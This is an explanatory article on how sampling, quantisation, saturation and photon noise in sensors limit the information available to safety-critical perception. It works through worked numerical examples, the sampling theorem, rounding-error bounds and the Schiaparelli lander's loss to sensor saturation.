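# Does digitising sensor data lose information that safety-critical perception needs?

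## What happens to a physical signal when it is digitised?

Digitising converts a continuous physical signal, such as light, sound, pressure or motion, into a finite list of numbers that a computer can store. This involves sampling, which records the signal only at separate moments or places, and quantisation, which rounds each recorded value to one of a finite set of levels. An analogue-to-digital converter does both to an electrical signal, and almost every modern camera, radar, microphone and motion sensor depends on one. Digitising loses some distinctions in the signal, because a finite list of rounded numbers cannot represent the infinitely many values a continuous signal can take.

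The information lost in digitising rarely matters in a holiday photograph, but it may matter in safety-critical perception, the sensing and interpretation a machine relies on when a misreading could injure or kill someone. A car with automatic emergency braking has to find a pedestrian in its camera images early enough to stop. On some airliners, flight-control software acts on the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a false reading can make it push the nose down. A hospital heart monitor has to tell a lethal rhythm from a loose electrode. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, connects wrong sensor readings to factory explosions, airplane crashes and deaths caused by industrial robots. Those accidents are not evidence that digitising was at fault, because sensors can fail in many other ways.

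### From a pedestrian to a number

According to Xiao and colleagues, most sensors have a transducer that turns the physical stimulus into an electrical signal, followed by circuits that amplify, filter and digitise the signal, and then an interface that passes on the resulting numbers. A microphone roughly follows this order, but a camera filters the light before converting it to an electrical signal, and its pixels sample the image spatially before any amplification.

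Light from the coat passes through the lens and then, in many cameras, through an anti-aliasing filter. This filter weakens detail too fine for the pixel grid, which would otherwise appear in the image as a false, coarser pattern (aliasing). *Image Sensor Architecture*, a textbook chapter, describes a common design in which two layers of crystal split each ray into four. The four rays land at the corners of a tiny square, so every point on the sensor receives a blend of light from four points in the scene. If the square is one pixel wide, stripes that alternate between light and dark at every pixel come out as flat grey. The weave of the coat may be lost at this stage, by design. The chapter compares photographs of an air conditioner's coil from two near-identical Nikon cameras, one with the filter and one without. The filtered picture is blurrier but has far less false patterning.

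The light next reaches the transducer, which is a photodiode in each pixel, a patch of silicon in which an absorbed photon can free an electron. *Pixels and sensors* (2025), a chapter of an online textbook on imaging, explains that photons with wavelengths beyond about 1,100 nanometres lack the energy to do this. The pedestrian's body heat radiates mostly at wavelengths several times longer than that, so one of the best clues to a living person on a cold evening never enters the camera's electronics. This loss comes from the choice of detector, not from digitising, and a thermal camera would avoid it.

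The pixel then adds up every electron it collects over its whole surface, the whole exposure and all the wavelengths that reach it. This is the sampling step, and it leaves one total per pixel per frame. The total does not record where in the pixel the light fell, when during the exposure it arrived or what mixture of wavelengths it contained. (Colour cameras place tinted filters over neighbouring pixels, which yields three broad bands rather than the full spectrum.) At 30 frames a second an exposure can last about 33 milliseconds, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 46 centimetres in that time. Most sensors also expose their rows one after another. *Pixels and sensors* shows the effect of this in a film shot from a Japanese bullet train, where straight telephone poles lean to one side.

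At dusk, a pixel has very little charge to add up. *Sensor parameters* (2025), from the same textbook, gives the example of a pixel one micrometre square in a dim scene, which might receive 200 photons in an exposure. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies between exposures by about the square root of its average, here 14 photons or 7%. This fluctuation follows from basic physics and is equal for all types of camera, according to the camera-testing standard of the European machine-vision industry body (EMVA, 2021). Of the 200 photons, perhaps 150 free an electron that the pixel keeps.

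Those 150 electrons change the voltage on a tiny capacitor, and an amplifier enlarges the change. Amplification by itself keeps different signals distinct, but it enlarges the noise along with the signal. The circuits also add some noise of their own, including electrons that heat frees even in complete darkness. Below a certain level of light, called the noise floor, the pixel's output no longer distinguishes a faint signal from none. A pixel can also hold only a limited number of electrons, and once it is full, or saturated, any brighter light gives the same reading. A camera that raises its gain to bring out the coat will saturate sooner on the headlights behind it.

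The quantiser is the last stage. In the type most common in image sensors, a reference voltage rises steadily while a counter runs, and the circuit records the count when the reference crosses the pixel's voltage. *Image Sensor Architecture* gives the stored number as (V / Vmax) × (2^L − 1), rounded down, where V is the pixel's voltage, Vmax the largest voltage the converter accepts and L the number of bits. If the pixel is full at 6,000 electrons and the converter has 8 bits, with levels from 0 to 255, the coat's 150 electrons give 6.4, which the camera stores as 6.

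### Different scenes, the same number

Nearly every step is therefore many-to-one, meaning that more than one input leads to the same output. The table uses the same imaginary pixel and leaves out random noise.

| Step | One input | A different input | Result of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photodiode | 200 photons of a colour that frees an electron three times in four | 300 photons of a colour that does so half the time | 150 electrons |
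| Pixel area | Light on the left half only | Equal light on the right half only | 150 electrons |
| Exposure | Steady light throughout | Twice the light for half the time, then darkness | 150 electrons |
| Quantiser | 142 electrons, from the coat | 164 electrons, from the road behind it | Level 6 |
| Saturation | A lamp that just fills the pixel | A lamp ten times as bright | Level 255 |

The two inputs cannot be told apart from the stored 6. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026), a paper on generative models, gives the general criterion that information disappears where different messages converge on the same message. The fourth row is the worrying one because the coat and the road are stored as the same number, so the pedestrian's outline is lost at that pixel.

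The losses in these rows have different remedies, though. With a 12-bit converter, each level would span about 1.5 electrons instead of 23.5, which would be fine enough to distinguish the coat from the road. A pixel that could hold more charge would saturate at a higher light level. No converter can prevent the loss in the photodiode row, because the colours merge before there is a voltage to convert. Much of the loss that people attribute to digitisation happens while the signal is still analogue.

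Noise makes the same scene produce different readings at different times. For example, a reading of 150 electrons might come from a patch that averages 142 or one that averages 164. The two patches' ranges of readings overlap without being identical, so a single reading isn't enough to tell which patch produced it. Comparing this partial overlap with exact merging on one scale requires a measure of information.

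### Information as reduced uncertainty

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, defined a measure of information in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He treated a message as one choice from a set of possible messages and set its meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. The information a message carries is the amount by which it reduces the receiver's uncertainty. For a question with two possible answers, of probability p and q, the uncertainty in bits is H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q). It is zero when one answer is certain and reaches its maximum of one bit when both are equally likely.

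Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one thing from observing another. If a pedestrian is equally likely to be in the lane or not, the uncertainty is one bit. A camera reading that shows for certain whether one is there supplies one bit of information, and a reading that would look the same either way supplies none. A reading that points to the right answer nine times in ten, whether or not a pedestrian is there, leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty and so supplies about 0.53.

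*Information-driven design of imaging systems* (Pinkard, Kabuli and colleagues, 2024) simulates an object that is equally likely to be one point of light or two nearby points, each half as bright, so telling which it is takes one bit of information. A driver might face a similar question when a distant light could be a motorcycle or a car. An ideal classifier is always right if the measurement carries that full bit, but can only guess, and is right half the time, if it carries none. The paper also shows that a blurrier image can carry more information than a sharper one if it is sufficiently less noisy, so pixel count alone is a poor guide to how much information a camera preserves.

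Shannon's measure is an average that does not weight information by its importance, which matters for safety. If a pedestrian stands in the lane in one frame out of a thousand, the uncertainty about whether anyone is there comes to about 0.011 bits per frame. A camera could lose all of that information, and so miss every pedestrian, while keeping almost all the information about buildings, sky and road surface.

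### Why later processing cannot put it back

It is tempting to think that good enough software could repair the record. A theorem, the data-processing inequality, rules this out. Write S for the scene, N for the stored numbers and D for anything that software computes from them: a sharpened image, a list of detected objects, a decision to brake. If D depends on the scene only by way of N, then

I(S; D) ≤ I(S; N),

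where I stands for mutual information. The proof is short. Count the information that N and D together carry about the scene, in two ways. Start with N: adding D contributes nothing new, because D came from N, so the total is I(S; N). Now start with D: adding N contributes something or nothing, and on average never less than nothing, so the total is at least I(S; D). Both counts describe the same total, and the inequality follows. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* adds the detail that matters for the table: a step that merely renames values one-to-one keeps all the information, while a step that merges or drops values can never raise it.

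The theorem limits how much information any software can extract, and real software may extract far less. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with intercepted enemy messages. When encrypted, they carry a great deal of Shannon information about the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. If we count only the information that a limited computer can extract, computation can create information, and the inequality fails for that narrower quantity. This is why a newer neural network can find a pedestrian in old footage where its predecessor found none, using evidence that was already in the recorded numbers. But if the coat and the road are both recorded as 6 and nothing else in the record separates them, no network can distinguish them.

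Prior knowledge can still produce a good guess. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) uses the example of a deck from which someone has removed the black cards. A player who knows this can correctly predict "red" every time without seeing a card, but still cannot tell whether the card on the table is a heart or a diamond. Similarly, a network trained on millions of street scenes may interpret a dim upright smudge beside a crossing as a person, because such smudges usually are people. The guess is often right, but it relies on what the network learned from other scenes. Additional evidence has to come from the scene itself, through a second sensor or a later frame. The theorem allows for this because such evidence is not derived from the first set of numbers.

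### Indifferent nature and a deliberate opponent

How much a guess can be trusted depends on where the signals come from. In a benign environment, the signals do not depend on the system's weaknesses. Dusk, rain and low sun can severely degrade a camera's images, but they occur regardless of how many bits its converter has. In an adversarial environment, someone chooses signals to exploit those weaknesses. According to Xiao and colleagues, most research on sensor attacks assumes an attacker who cannot touch the target device but has studied an identical one and owns ordinary equipment such as speakers, laser emitters and antennas.

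In a benign environment, the table's rows describe coincidences, and an engineer can estimate how often they happen. If the coat matches the road that closely on one evening in ten thousand, the engineer can weigh that figure against the other risks of driving. But an opponent who knows the rows can produce the rare match every time, so its natural frequency no longer indicates the danger. Averages, including Shannon's, are then not enough. The designer needs a worst-case bound, a limit that holds for every signal the opponent can send.

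Two questions follow. The first is whether sampling and quantisation must merge scenes that differ, or do so only when a designer samples too sparsely or rounds too coarsely. The second is whether engineers can bound the remaining loss by stating in advance how far apart two scenes can be and still give the same numbers, and then keep a safety margin at least that wide. For the coat and the road, the bound is just under 24 electrons, but it holds only if the charge in the pixel came from the light of the scene.

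## Does sampling necessarily lose information?

Sampling alone does not necessarily lose information. If a signal contains no frequency at or above half the sampling rate, its samples determine it completely, including its value at every moment between them. This is the sampling theorem, which most engineers learn in the form Shannon (1949) gave in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*. People can hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz), so a compact disc, with 44,100 samples a second, can in principle hold everything a listener could hear.

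Almost any signal is a sum of sine waves, and its spectrum is the amount of each frequency in that sum. Shannon's wording leaves a gap at exactly half the sampling rate. If a sensor samples a 50 Hz wave 100 times a second, always just as the wave crosses zero, it records only zeros. Careful statements of the theorem therefore require that the signal contain no frequencies at or above half the sampling rate.

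Infinitely many curves pass through any set of samples, but only one of them has no frequencies at or above half the sampling rate. If the signal meets that condition, its samples therefore determine its value between readings too. Shannon's informal reason was that a signal cannot change to a substantially new value in less than half a cycle of its highest frequency. That is a good guide but not strictly true, because mathematicians have constructed band-limited signals that oscillate, for a while, much faster than their highest frequency, though these signals have enormous energy elsewhere. The theorem covers them too, because its proof does not use the informal reason.

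Engineers on three continents reached the theorem separately, as Ferreira and Higgins (2011) recount in *The Establishment of Sampling as a Scientific Principle*. Kotel'nikov published it in Russia in 1933, and Someya published it in Japan in the same year as Shannon, who described it as common knowledge among communication engineers. By 1939, Herbert Raabe had built a telephone system in Germany that carried several calls on one line by sampling each in turn, and he needed to know how often to sample. He calculated that switching a tone of frequency f on and off fs times a second creates extra tones at fs − f, fs + f, 2fs − f and so on. A filter can remove these and leave the original only if the lowest, fs − f, is above f, so f must be less than half of fs.

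### Why the samples are enough

Raabe's extra tones reappear in the general proof as copies of the whole spectrum. Suppose the samples are T seconds apart, so that the sampling rate is fs = 1/T, and write x(t) for the signal and X(f) for its spectrum. Anyone who has the samples can calculate

Xs(f) = T Σₙ x(nT) e^(−2πifnT),

where n runs over all whole numbers. Raising f by fs multiplies the nth term by e^(−2πin), which equals 1, so Xs repeats itself every fs. Two waves whose frequencies differ by fs also agree at every sampling moment, so Xs adds their contributions together. The result is

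Xs(f) = Σₖ X(f − k·fs),

which is the original spectrum plus a copy of it shifted by every multiple of the sampling rate.

If X is zero at and beyond half the sampling rate, the copies lie side by side without overlapping, and the middle one is the original. Keeping that one and deleting the rest recovers the spectrum, and the spectrum determines the signal. In terms of the signal itself, the recipe is

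x(t) = Σₙ x(nT) sinc((t − nT)/T), with sinc(u) = sin(πu)/(πu).

Each sample contributes a pulse, scaled by the sample's value. Before scaling, the pulse equals 1 at its own sampling moment and 0 at every other. The scaled pulses add up to the signal.

The proof requires only that the copies do not overlap, so a high-frequency signal can be sampled at well below twice its highest frequency if its band is narrow. Raabe also noticed this. A radio signal confined between 100 and 102 million Hz needs 4 million samples a second, not 204 million. Landau proved that no stable scheme can use fewer samples per second than twice the width of the occupied band, as Jerri (1977) reports in *The Shannon Sampling Theorem*, a review of the theorem's extensions. The engineer must also know in advance which band the signal occupies, because at 4 million samples a second a signal between 0 and 2 million Hz could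 give the same numbers.

### Tones that share their samples

Overlapping copies produce aliasing. Consider a sensor that samples 100 times a second and receives a 101 Hz tone. Its nth reading is

cos(2π · 101 · n/100) = cos(2πn + 2πn/100) = cos(2πn/100),

which is also the nth reading of a 1 Hz tone. The 101 Hz tone completes one extra full turn between samples, and a full turn leaves no trace in the reading. A 100 Hz tone completes exactly one turn between samples, so every reading is the same.

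| Sample | Turns completed at 1 Hz | Turns completed at 101 Hz | Reading in both cases | Turns completed at 100 Hz | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.81 | 10 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 25.25 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | −1 | 50 | 1 |

Film viewers know the effect from wagon wheels that seem to turn slowly or backwards. In a motion sensor it could do more harm, since a sensor with no filter that samples 100 times a second would record a 100 Hz vibration as a steady push. (An attacker can supply such a vibration on purpose.)

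No algorithm that uses only these samples can tell the 1 Hz tone from the 101 Hz tone, because both produce the same list of numbers, just as the coat and the road both produced a 6. If the tones require different actions, a deterministic algorithm takes the same action for both and is wrong for at least one. Randomness doesn't help. An algorithm that chooses the 1 Hz action with probability p does so for both tones, so it errs with probability 1 − p on the 1 Hz tone and p on the 101 Hz tone, and at least one of these is a half or more. Unlike the data-processing inequality, this argument needs no assumption about how often each tone occurs.

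A neural network may still produce a confident answer. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) examines this problem in AI-based image reconstruction. The kernel of a measurement is the set of signals that it maps to zero. Subtracting the 1 Hz tone from the 101 Hz tone gives a signal whose samples are all zero, so the difference is in the kernel of the sensor above. The paper traces two failures, invented detail and extreme sensitivity to small changes in the input, to kernels of this kind. These failures are not rare where they occur, and standard training may encourage them.

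A second sensor can separate the tones. If it samples 90 times a second, the 1 Hz tone still looks like 1 Hz, but the 101 Hz tone looks like 11 Hz. Some higher tones remain ambiguous. If both sensors start together, tones of 1 Hz and 901 Hz give identical readings on each, because 900 is a multiple of both sampling rates.

The usual remedy is an anti-aliasing filter ahead of the sampler. If it weakens the 101 Hz tone a thousandfold, the false 1 Hz tone is a thousandth as large, but the 101 Hz tone is lost. A camera's exposure acts as a crude anti-aliasing filter in time. At 30 frames a second, an exposure that lasts the whole frame averages out a 30 Hz flicker entirely but leaves about a fifth of a 45 Hz flicker. The much shorter exposures used in bright daylight remove very little flicker.

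### Where the premises give way

Strictly, no real recording satisfies the theorem's condition. A band-limited signal of finite energy is a sum of sine waves over a limited range of frequencies, which makes it so smooth that its behaviour on any short interval determines it everywhere. If it is zero throughout one interval, it is always zero. So a signal that starts and stops, unless it is zero throughout, must contain arbitrarily high frequencies. Shannon acknowledged that a signal cannot be confined exactly in both frequency and time. Bodmann, Melas and colleagues make the same point about practical converters and add that real filters only approximate the theory's ideal ones.

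Jerri cites a proof that past samples alone can predict a band-limited signal as accurately as desired, if they arrive at more than twice the minimum rate. If a street scene were strictly band-limited, perfect readings of the quiet street at that rate would already reveal that a child was about to run into it. The sudden events that matter most to a braking system fit the sampling theorem's band limit worst. They may still fit it closely enough if they have little content above half the sampling rate, but an engineer needs a figure for how little.

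The theorem also assumes exact samples, though ordinary noise does little harm. If the errors in the samples are independent and equally large on average, the reconstructed signal is only as noisy as the samples, because the squares of the pulse weights add up to exactly 1. But *On numerical realizations of Shannon's sampling theorem* (2023) shows that the reconstruction formula is not robust when the only guarantee is that each error stays below some limit, and that its convergence may break down completely. The pulses fade only in inverse proportion to distance, so errors whose signs match those of the pulses keep adding up. Halfway between two samples, errors of size ε in the nearest 2,000 samples can add up to about 5.6ε, and errors in the nearest 2 million to about 10ε. This total grows slowly but without limit as more samples are included. Random errors are extremely unlikely to line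 up this way across 2 million samples, but someone who can choose the errors could make them do so.

Some sampling schemes fail even with ordinary noise. Shannon remarked that a signal can be rebuilt from numbers other than evenly spaced values, such as its value and rate of change at every second sampling point. That scheme is stable, but Cheung and Marks (1985), in *Ill-posed sampling theorems*, showed that several similar schemes are ill-posed, meaning that a small amount of noise in the data can make the reconstruction unstable. They proved that this happens whenever one of the pulses used to rebuild the signal has infinite energy, meaning that the area under its square is infinite.

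To see why, suppose each sample carries independent noise of variance σ² and φ is the pulse attached to it. The variance of the error at time t is σ² Σ φ(t − nT)², where T is now the spacing of the samples that use this pulse. Its average over one sampling interval is σ²/T times the area under φ². If that area is infinite, so is the average, however small σ is. Brown and Cabrera (1991) restate the result in these terms in *On well-posedness of the Papoulis generalized sampling expansion*.

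One of Cheung and Marks's examples alternates readings of a signal with readings of its rate of change. A sensor might read a swinging load's position, then its speed, then its position again, at the lowest rate the theorem allows. If the load swings at half the highest permitted frequency, it can pass through the centre at every position reading and pause at the end of its arc at every speed reading, so every reading is zero. A long swing that slowly fades gives readings very close to zero, which noise easily swamps. In theory the readings still determine this motion, but no real instrument could recover it. Reading position and speed together, half as often, avoids the problem because the speed is greatest when the position is zero.

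The reconstruction formula also uses every sample, past and future, while a machine has a limited number and must act now. Sampling faster than the minimum rate helps because it allows pulses that fade more quickly. Jerri gives an example from Helms and Thomas, in which a signal with nothing above 750 Hz is sampled 2,000 times a second. With the standard pulses and 49 samples around the moment of interest, the error is at most about 7% of the signal's peak. With faster-fading pulses and the same 49 samples, the limit is about 0.07%. But 24 of those samples lie in the future, so the result comes 12 milliseconds late. Waiting for 24 future frames from a camera that takes 30 a second would take 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres a second travels 24 metres.

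### Two bounds and what they assume

When the condition holds only approximately, engineers can bound the damage. Write x̂(t) for the signal that the formula rebuilds from exact samples. Then

|x(t) − x̂(t)| ≤ 2 ∫ |X(f)| df,

where the integral covers all frequencies, positive and negative, at or beyond half the sampling rate. Each wave below half the sampling rate comes back correctly. Each wave at or beyond it comes back as an alias of the same size, and two waves of equal size can differ by at most twice that size. Adding up these differences gives the bound. Butzer, Schmeisser and Stens (2012), in *Basic relations valid for the Bernstein space B2σ and their extensions*, give a full proof and trace the result to Weiss in 1963 and Brown in 1967. Brown (1967), in *On the error in reconstructing a non-bandlimited function*, treated signals whose band does not start at zero, and Jerri reports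 that Brown also proved that the factor of 2 cannot be made smaller.

If the 100 Hz tone has height A, the integral is also A, and the error can be at most 2A. The samples all equal A, so the formula rebuilds a constant signal of A. Halfway between samples, the true tone is −A, and the error reaches the bound of 2A. A filter that weakens the tone a thousandfold lowers the bound to 0.002A.

The other bound requires only a limit on how fast the signal changes, not its spectrum or a reconstruction. If the signal changes by at most L per second and the samples are T seconds apart, every moment lies within T/2 of some sample, so the nearest sample is off by at most LT/2. For example, if a car closes on an obstacle at up to 30 metres a second and its camera takes 30 frames a second, the gap shrinks by at most 1 metre between frames. The nearest frame then gives the gap to within half a metre, assuming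 the software measures it exactly in each frame. However, the nearest frame may lie in the future, so a system that has to act on the latest frame can be wrong by almost the full LT, here 1 metre, before counting processing time.

This simpler method needs many more samples. A band-limited signal with highest frequency B and peak size M can change as fast as 2πBM per second, so keeping the nearest sample within 1% of M for every such signal takes about 314B samples a second, or 157 times the theorem's minimum. The bound is also useful only for quantities whose rate of change is physically limited. A pedestrian's position is one, since even a sprinter at 12 metres a second moves only 40 centimetres between frames. A pixel's brightness has no useful L, because it can jump when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

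Samples cannot establish the assumption behind either bound, though they can sometimes show that an assumed limit on the rate of change is wrong. If an engineer assumes a closing speed of at most 30 metres a second and an oncoming car makes it 60, the next frame could show the gap 2 metres shorter, which the assumption rules out. Readings within the limit don't prove the assumption, because the gap could have shrunk and widened again between frames. The assumption that the signal has no frequencies above half the sampling rate is harder to check. Jerri reports Landau's observation that any list of numbers whose squares have a finite sum is the set of samples of some band-limited signal, so no finite record can contradict this assumption. Evidence for it has to come from outside the samples, such as a measurement of the filter or knowledge of how fast the source can vary.

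## Does quantisation necessarily lose information?

Quantising a continuous value does lose information in the strict sense. N bits can represent at most 2^N different numbers, so each number a converter stores stands for an interval of values. More bits make the intervals narrower, but specifying an exact real number would take infinitely many. Shannon made this point in 1948 and then remarked that it "evades the real issue", because in practice people want a continuous signal only to within some tolerance.

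Sampling loses no information if the signal's bandwidth is low enough, but rounding a continuous value loses information whatever the bandwidth. The effect on safety depends on how large the error can get and whether the lost digits contained information about the scene.

### The size of the rounding error

Suppose a converter accepts a range of values R and divides it into 2^N equal steps. Each step has width

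Δ = R / 2^N.

If software takes the middle of the step as its estimate, the original value lies at most Δ/2 away. This is a worst-case bound, since it holds for every value within the range. The typical error is smaller. If the value is equally likely to lie anywhere in the step, the mean squared error is

(1/Δ) ∫ e² de = Δ²/12, with e running from −Δ/2 to Δ/2,

and its square root is Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ. One more bit halves Δ and so cuts the mean squared error to a quarter. In decibels (dB), the logarithmic scale that engineers use for ratios of power, a factor of four is about 6, hence the rule of thumb that each bit adds 6 dB to the ratio of signal to rounding error. Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, a survey of the field, trace the rule to papers of 1948 and find the Δ²/12 formula, somewhat disguised, in work by Sheppard from 1898.

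With 8 bits, the earlier pixel's steps are about 23.5 electrons, so the error is at most 11.8 electrons and its root-mean-square value is 6.8. With 12 bits, the maximum error falls to 0.7 electrons and the root-mean-square error to 0.4.

### Beyond the range

The half-step limit on error applies only within the converter's range. A saturated reading shows only that the value was at least that high, so the error has no limit. Extra bits don't help if they only divide the same range more finely, and with a fixed number of bits, a wider range makes every step coarser. In *Channel Capacity under the Subtractive Dithered Quantization Model*, Atrsaei, Sarkiss and Wigger (2026) calculated that widening the range of an eight-level receiver reduced the information it could receive when the signal was weak compared with the noise, and increased it when the signal was strong.

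Saturation led to the loss of Schiaparelli, a test lander that the European Space Agency sent to Mars in 2016. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry's report, describes the sequence. When the parachute opened, the capsule swung so fast that its rotation sensor saturated and raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the capsule was turning steadily at the sensor's limit, although it was swinging back and forth. As a result, the software's estimate of the capsule's orientation was about 165 degrees wrong, almost upside down. It calculated altitude by multiplying the radar's distance reading by the cosine of the capsule's tilt, which is negative beyond 90 degrees, so the lander appeared to be underground. The lander dropped its parachute and fired its thrusters for only three seconds while still about 3.7 kilometres up, then hit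 the surface at about 150 metres a second.

The designers had not considered guarding against saturation, although a simulation before the flight had shown rotation rates above 150 degrees a second. They also believed that the saturation flag would stay up for only 15 milliseconds, and according to Tolker-Nielsen the landing would probably have succeeded if it had. The software detected that the radar and the rotation sensor disagreed, but it was programmed to keep combining their readings. The saturated sensor briefly lost some information, and the software then treated its reading, which showed only a minimum rotation rate, as the actual rate.

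Experimental converters can avoid saturation by folding the signal, as an old car's mileage counter returns to zero after 99,999. Suppose a converter wraps from 1 to −1, and successive readings are 0.9 and −0.8. If the signal cannot change by as much as 1 between samples, it must have risen by 0.3 and wrapped, because the alternative is a fall of 1.7. *Difference-Based Recovery for Modulo Sampling* (2025) reports hardware that recovered signals up to 108 times larger than the converter's range. *FPGA-Enabled Modulo ADC with x100 Dynamic-Range Expansion* (2025) reports expanding the range more than 100-fold for signals within a bandwidth of 400,000 Hz. These designs assume a limit on how fast the signal changes instead of a limit on how large it gets. They cannot recover the signal if the transducer saturates before the converter, as happens when a camera pixel is full.

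### Was the fine detail ever there?

Within the range, the digits that rounding removes may describe only noise. Shannon worked out how much a noisy reading can carry. If the signal has average power P and the noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) with variance σ², one sample carries at most

½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits,

and it reaches this limit when the signal is Gaussian too. The limit is half a bit when signal and noise have equal power, 3.3 bits when the signal's power is 100 times the noise's, and about 10 bits when it is a million times. Only with no noise at all does it become infinite. If a converter stores a reading of the 100-to-1 kind in 16 bits, most of those bits describe the noise.

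A quantiser can discard an infinite amount of information without losing any that matters. *Signal Enhancement as Minimization of Relevant Information Loss* (2012) shows this with a signal that is either +1 or −1 plus noise spread evenly between two limits. If the noise never exceeds 1 in size, the sign of the reading always reveals the signal, so the remaining digits add nothing useful. If the noise ranges from −2 to 2, the paper's formulas give 0.5 bits of information about the signal for the full reading and only 0.19 for its sign. A reading of 2.5 could only have come from +1, but a reading of 0.5 could have come from either value, and the sign alone doesn't distinguish these two readings.

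### Dither

Rounding error depends on the signal, so it is not really noise. If a steady, noise-free voltage sits three tenths of a step above the nearest level, every reading is too low by that amount, and averaging a thousand readings does not reduce the error. Engineers can prevent this by adding a small random voltage, called dither, before rounding. If the dither is spread evenly over one full step, the voltage rounds up in 30% of readings and down in the rest, so the average of many readings approaches the true value.

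With subtractive dither, the system also knows each random voltage and subtracts it after rounding. Whatever the original value, its sum with the dither is equally likely to land anywhere within a step. The error is therefore spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 and is independent of the signal, as *Estimation from Quantized Gaussian Measurements* (2018) explains. This requires the sum to stay within the converter's range. *On the Capacity of the Dither-Quantized Gaussian Channel* (Koch, 2014) shows that such a reading carries the same information as an unrounded one with a little uniform noise added.

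Now take a step equal to the standard deviation of the noise, so Δ = σ. Rounding adds σ²/12 to the noise's variance, which brings the total to 13σ²/12. The total is no longer exactly Gaussian, but one of Shannon's theorems implies that, for a Gaussian signal, noise of any other shape does no more harm than Gaussian noise of the same variance. The loss is therefore at most

½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) − ½ log₂(1 + 12P/(13σ²)) < ½ log₂(13/12) ≈ 0.058 bits

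per sample, however strong the signal is. An infinitely fine converter would gain less than 0.06 bits over this one. The same calculation for other steps gives:

| Step, as a multiple of the noise's standard deviation | Increase in the noise's standard deviation | Upper limit on the loss, in bits per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.015 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.058 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 53% | 0.61 |

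The last column is not enough to reassure a safety engineer, because the presence of a rare pedestrian may amount to only 0.011 bits per frame. The middle column is more useful because it applies to any signal and any decision. Rounding with a step of σ does about as much harm as increasing an analogue sensor's noise by 4%.

Ordinary noise can also serve as dither. The coat and the road, at 142 and 164 electrons, both came out as level 6 because that example left noise out. Photons arrive at random, so each count varies by about 12 electrons, roughly half a step. About half of the coat's readings then fall below level 6, and about half of the road's fall above it, so their averages are close to 5.5 and 6.5. If each covers 16 pixels, the averages will almost always distinguish them. Averaging fails for a hand that covers one pixel in one frame, or when the steps are much larger than the noise.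 A 4-bit converter, with steps of 400 electrons, would store zero for both the coat and the road every time.

### One bit per reading

The coarsest converter stores only whether a reading is above or below zero. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the unrounded reading. A small signal s raises the chance of a positive reading from ½ to about ½ + s/(σ√(2π)). A yes-or-no result with even odds has a standard deviation of ½, so the shift is √(2/π) · s/σ standard deviations, compared with s/σ for the full reading. Information about a weak signal is proportional to the square of this shift, which gives the factor of 2/π. About 157 one-bit readings therefore carry as much information as 100 unrounded ones.

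A few more bits recover most of the capacity that one-bit quantisation loses. Koch cites numerical results in which two bits keep 95% of the capacity when signal and noise have equal power, and three bits keep 85% when the signal has 100 times the noise power. One bit keeps much less in the second case, since it can carry at most one of the 3.3 bits available.

Koch (2011), in *Asymmetric Quantizers Are Better at Low SNR*, showed that even the 36% loss for weak signals disappears if the threshold is moved away from zero and the sender uses suitably asymmetric signals. Radio engineers can use this result because they choose what to transmit, but camera designers can't choose the light that comes from a pedestrian.

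### Counting photons

The random arrival of photons also limits how precisely a pixel can measure brightness. *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) explains that only special quantum states of light can reduce this variation, and ordinary hot sources such as the sun do not produce them. A pixel that collects 150 electrons can measure the average brightness only to within about 8%, and measuring it to within 0.1% would take a million electrons.

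The number of electrons in a pixel is a whole number, so a sensor that counts them exactly loses nothing by storing an integer. Some cameras come close to exact counting. *Optimal Photon Counting with Fast, Low Noise Astronomical Imagers* (2026) describes a camera whose pixels most commonly have 0.22 electrons of readout noise in its quietest mode, although most are noisier. For a pixel with 0.22 electrons of noise, rounding to the nearest whole electron gives the right count about 98% of the time if the noise is Gaussian. Such a sensor mainly misses photons that never free an electron, such as 50 of the 200 from the pedestrian's coat.

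One-bit pixels can count photons if there are enough pixels. In *Bits from Photons*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2011) analysed a sensor with very small pixels, each of which records only whether at least one photon arrived. They proved that as the number of pixels grows, the precision of the brightness estimate approaches that of an ideal unquantised sensor. For example, if 150 photons fall at random on 10,000 such pixels, on average only about one goes uncounted because it lands on the same pixel as another. Photographic film works similarly, since each grain of silver salt is either exposed or not. The analysis leaves out thermal noise, which would switch some pixels on or off by mistake.

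In very dim light, even a perfect photon count carries little information about the scene, and no converter could improve on it. Ma, Laydevant and colleagues (2026), in *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference*, simulated photographs of clothing taken by a sensor with no noise except the random arrival of photons. Information about the type of garment fell rapidly once a frame contained fewer than about 10,000 to 100,000 photons, and at 1,000 it was hard to tell a pullover from a shirt by eye.

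Changing the light before detection did help. Ma and colleagues trained a system that projects a few learned patterns of light onto an object and records, for each pattern, only whether a detector registered a photon. In the laboratory it identified the type of garment 82% of the time from an average of 17 detected photons. However, the system controlled its own lighting and had to distinguish only ten types. A decision with more possible answers would generally need more photons.

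Physics may also limit how much detail exists. The Bekenstein bound limits the entropy of the matter in a region, a measure of how much information it could hold, to a constant times the region's size times its energy. On this argument, a finite object could never hold the infinitely many digits of a real number. With the usual constant, the limit for a one-kilogram camera with a radius of 10 centimetres is about 10^42 bits, so noise limits every real sensor long before this bound does.

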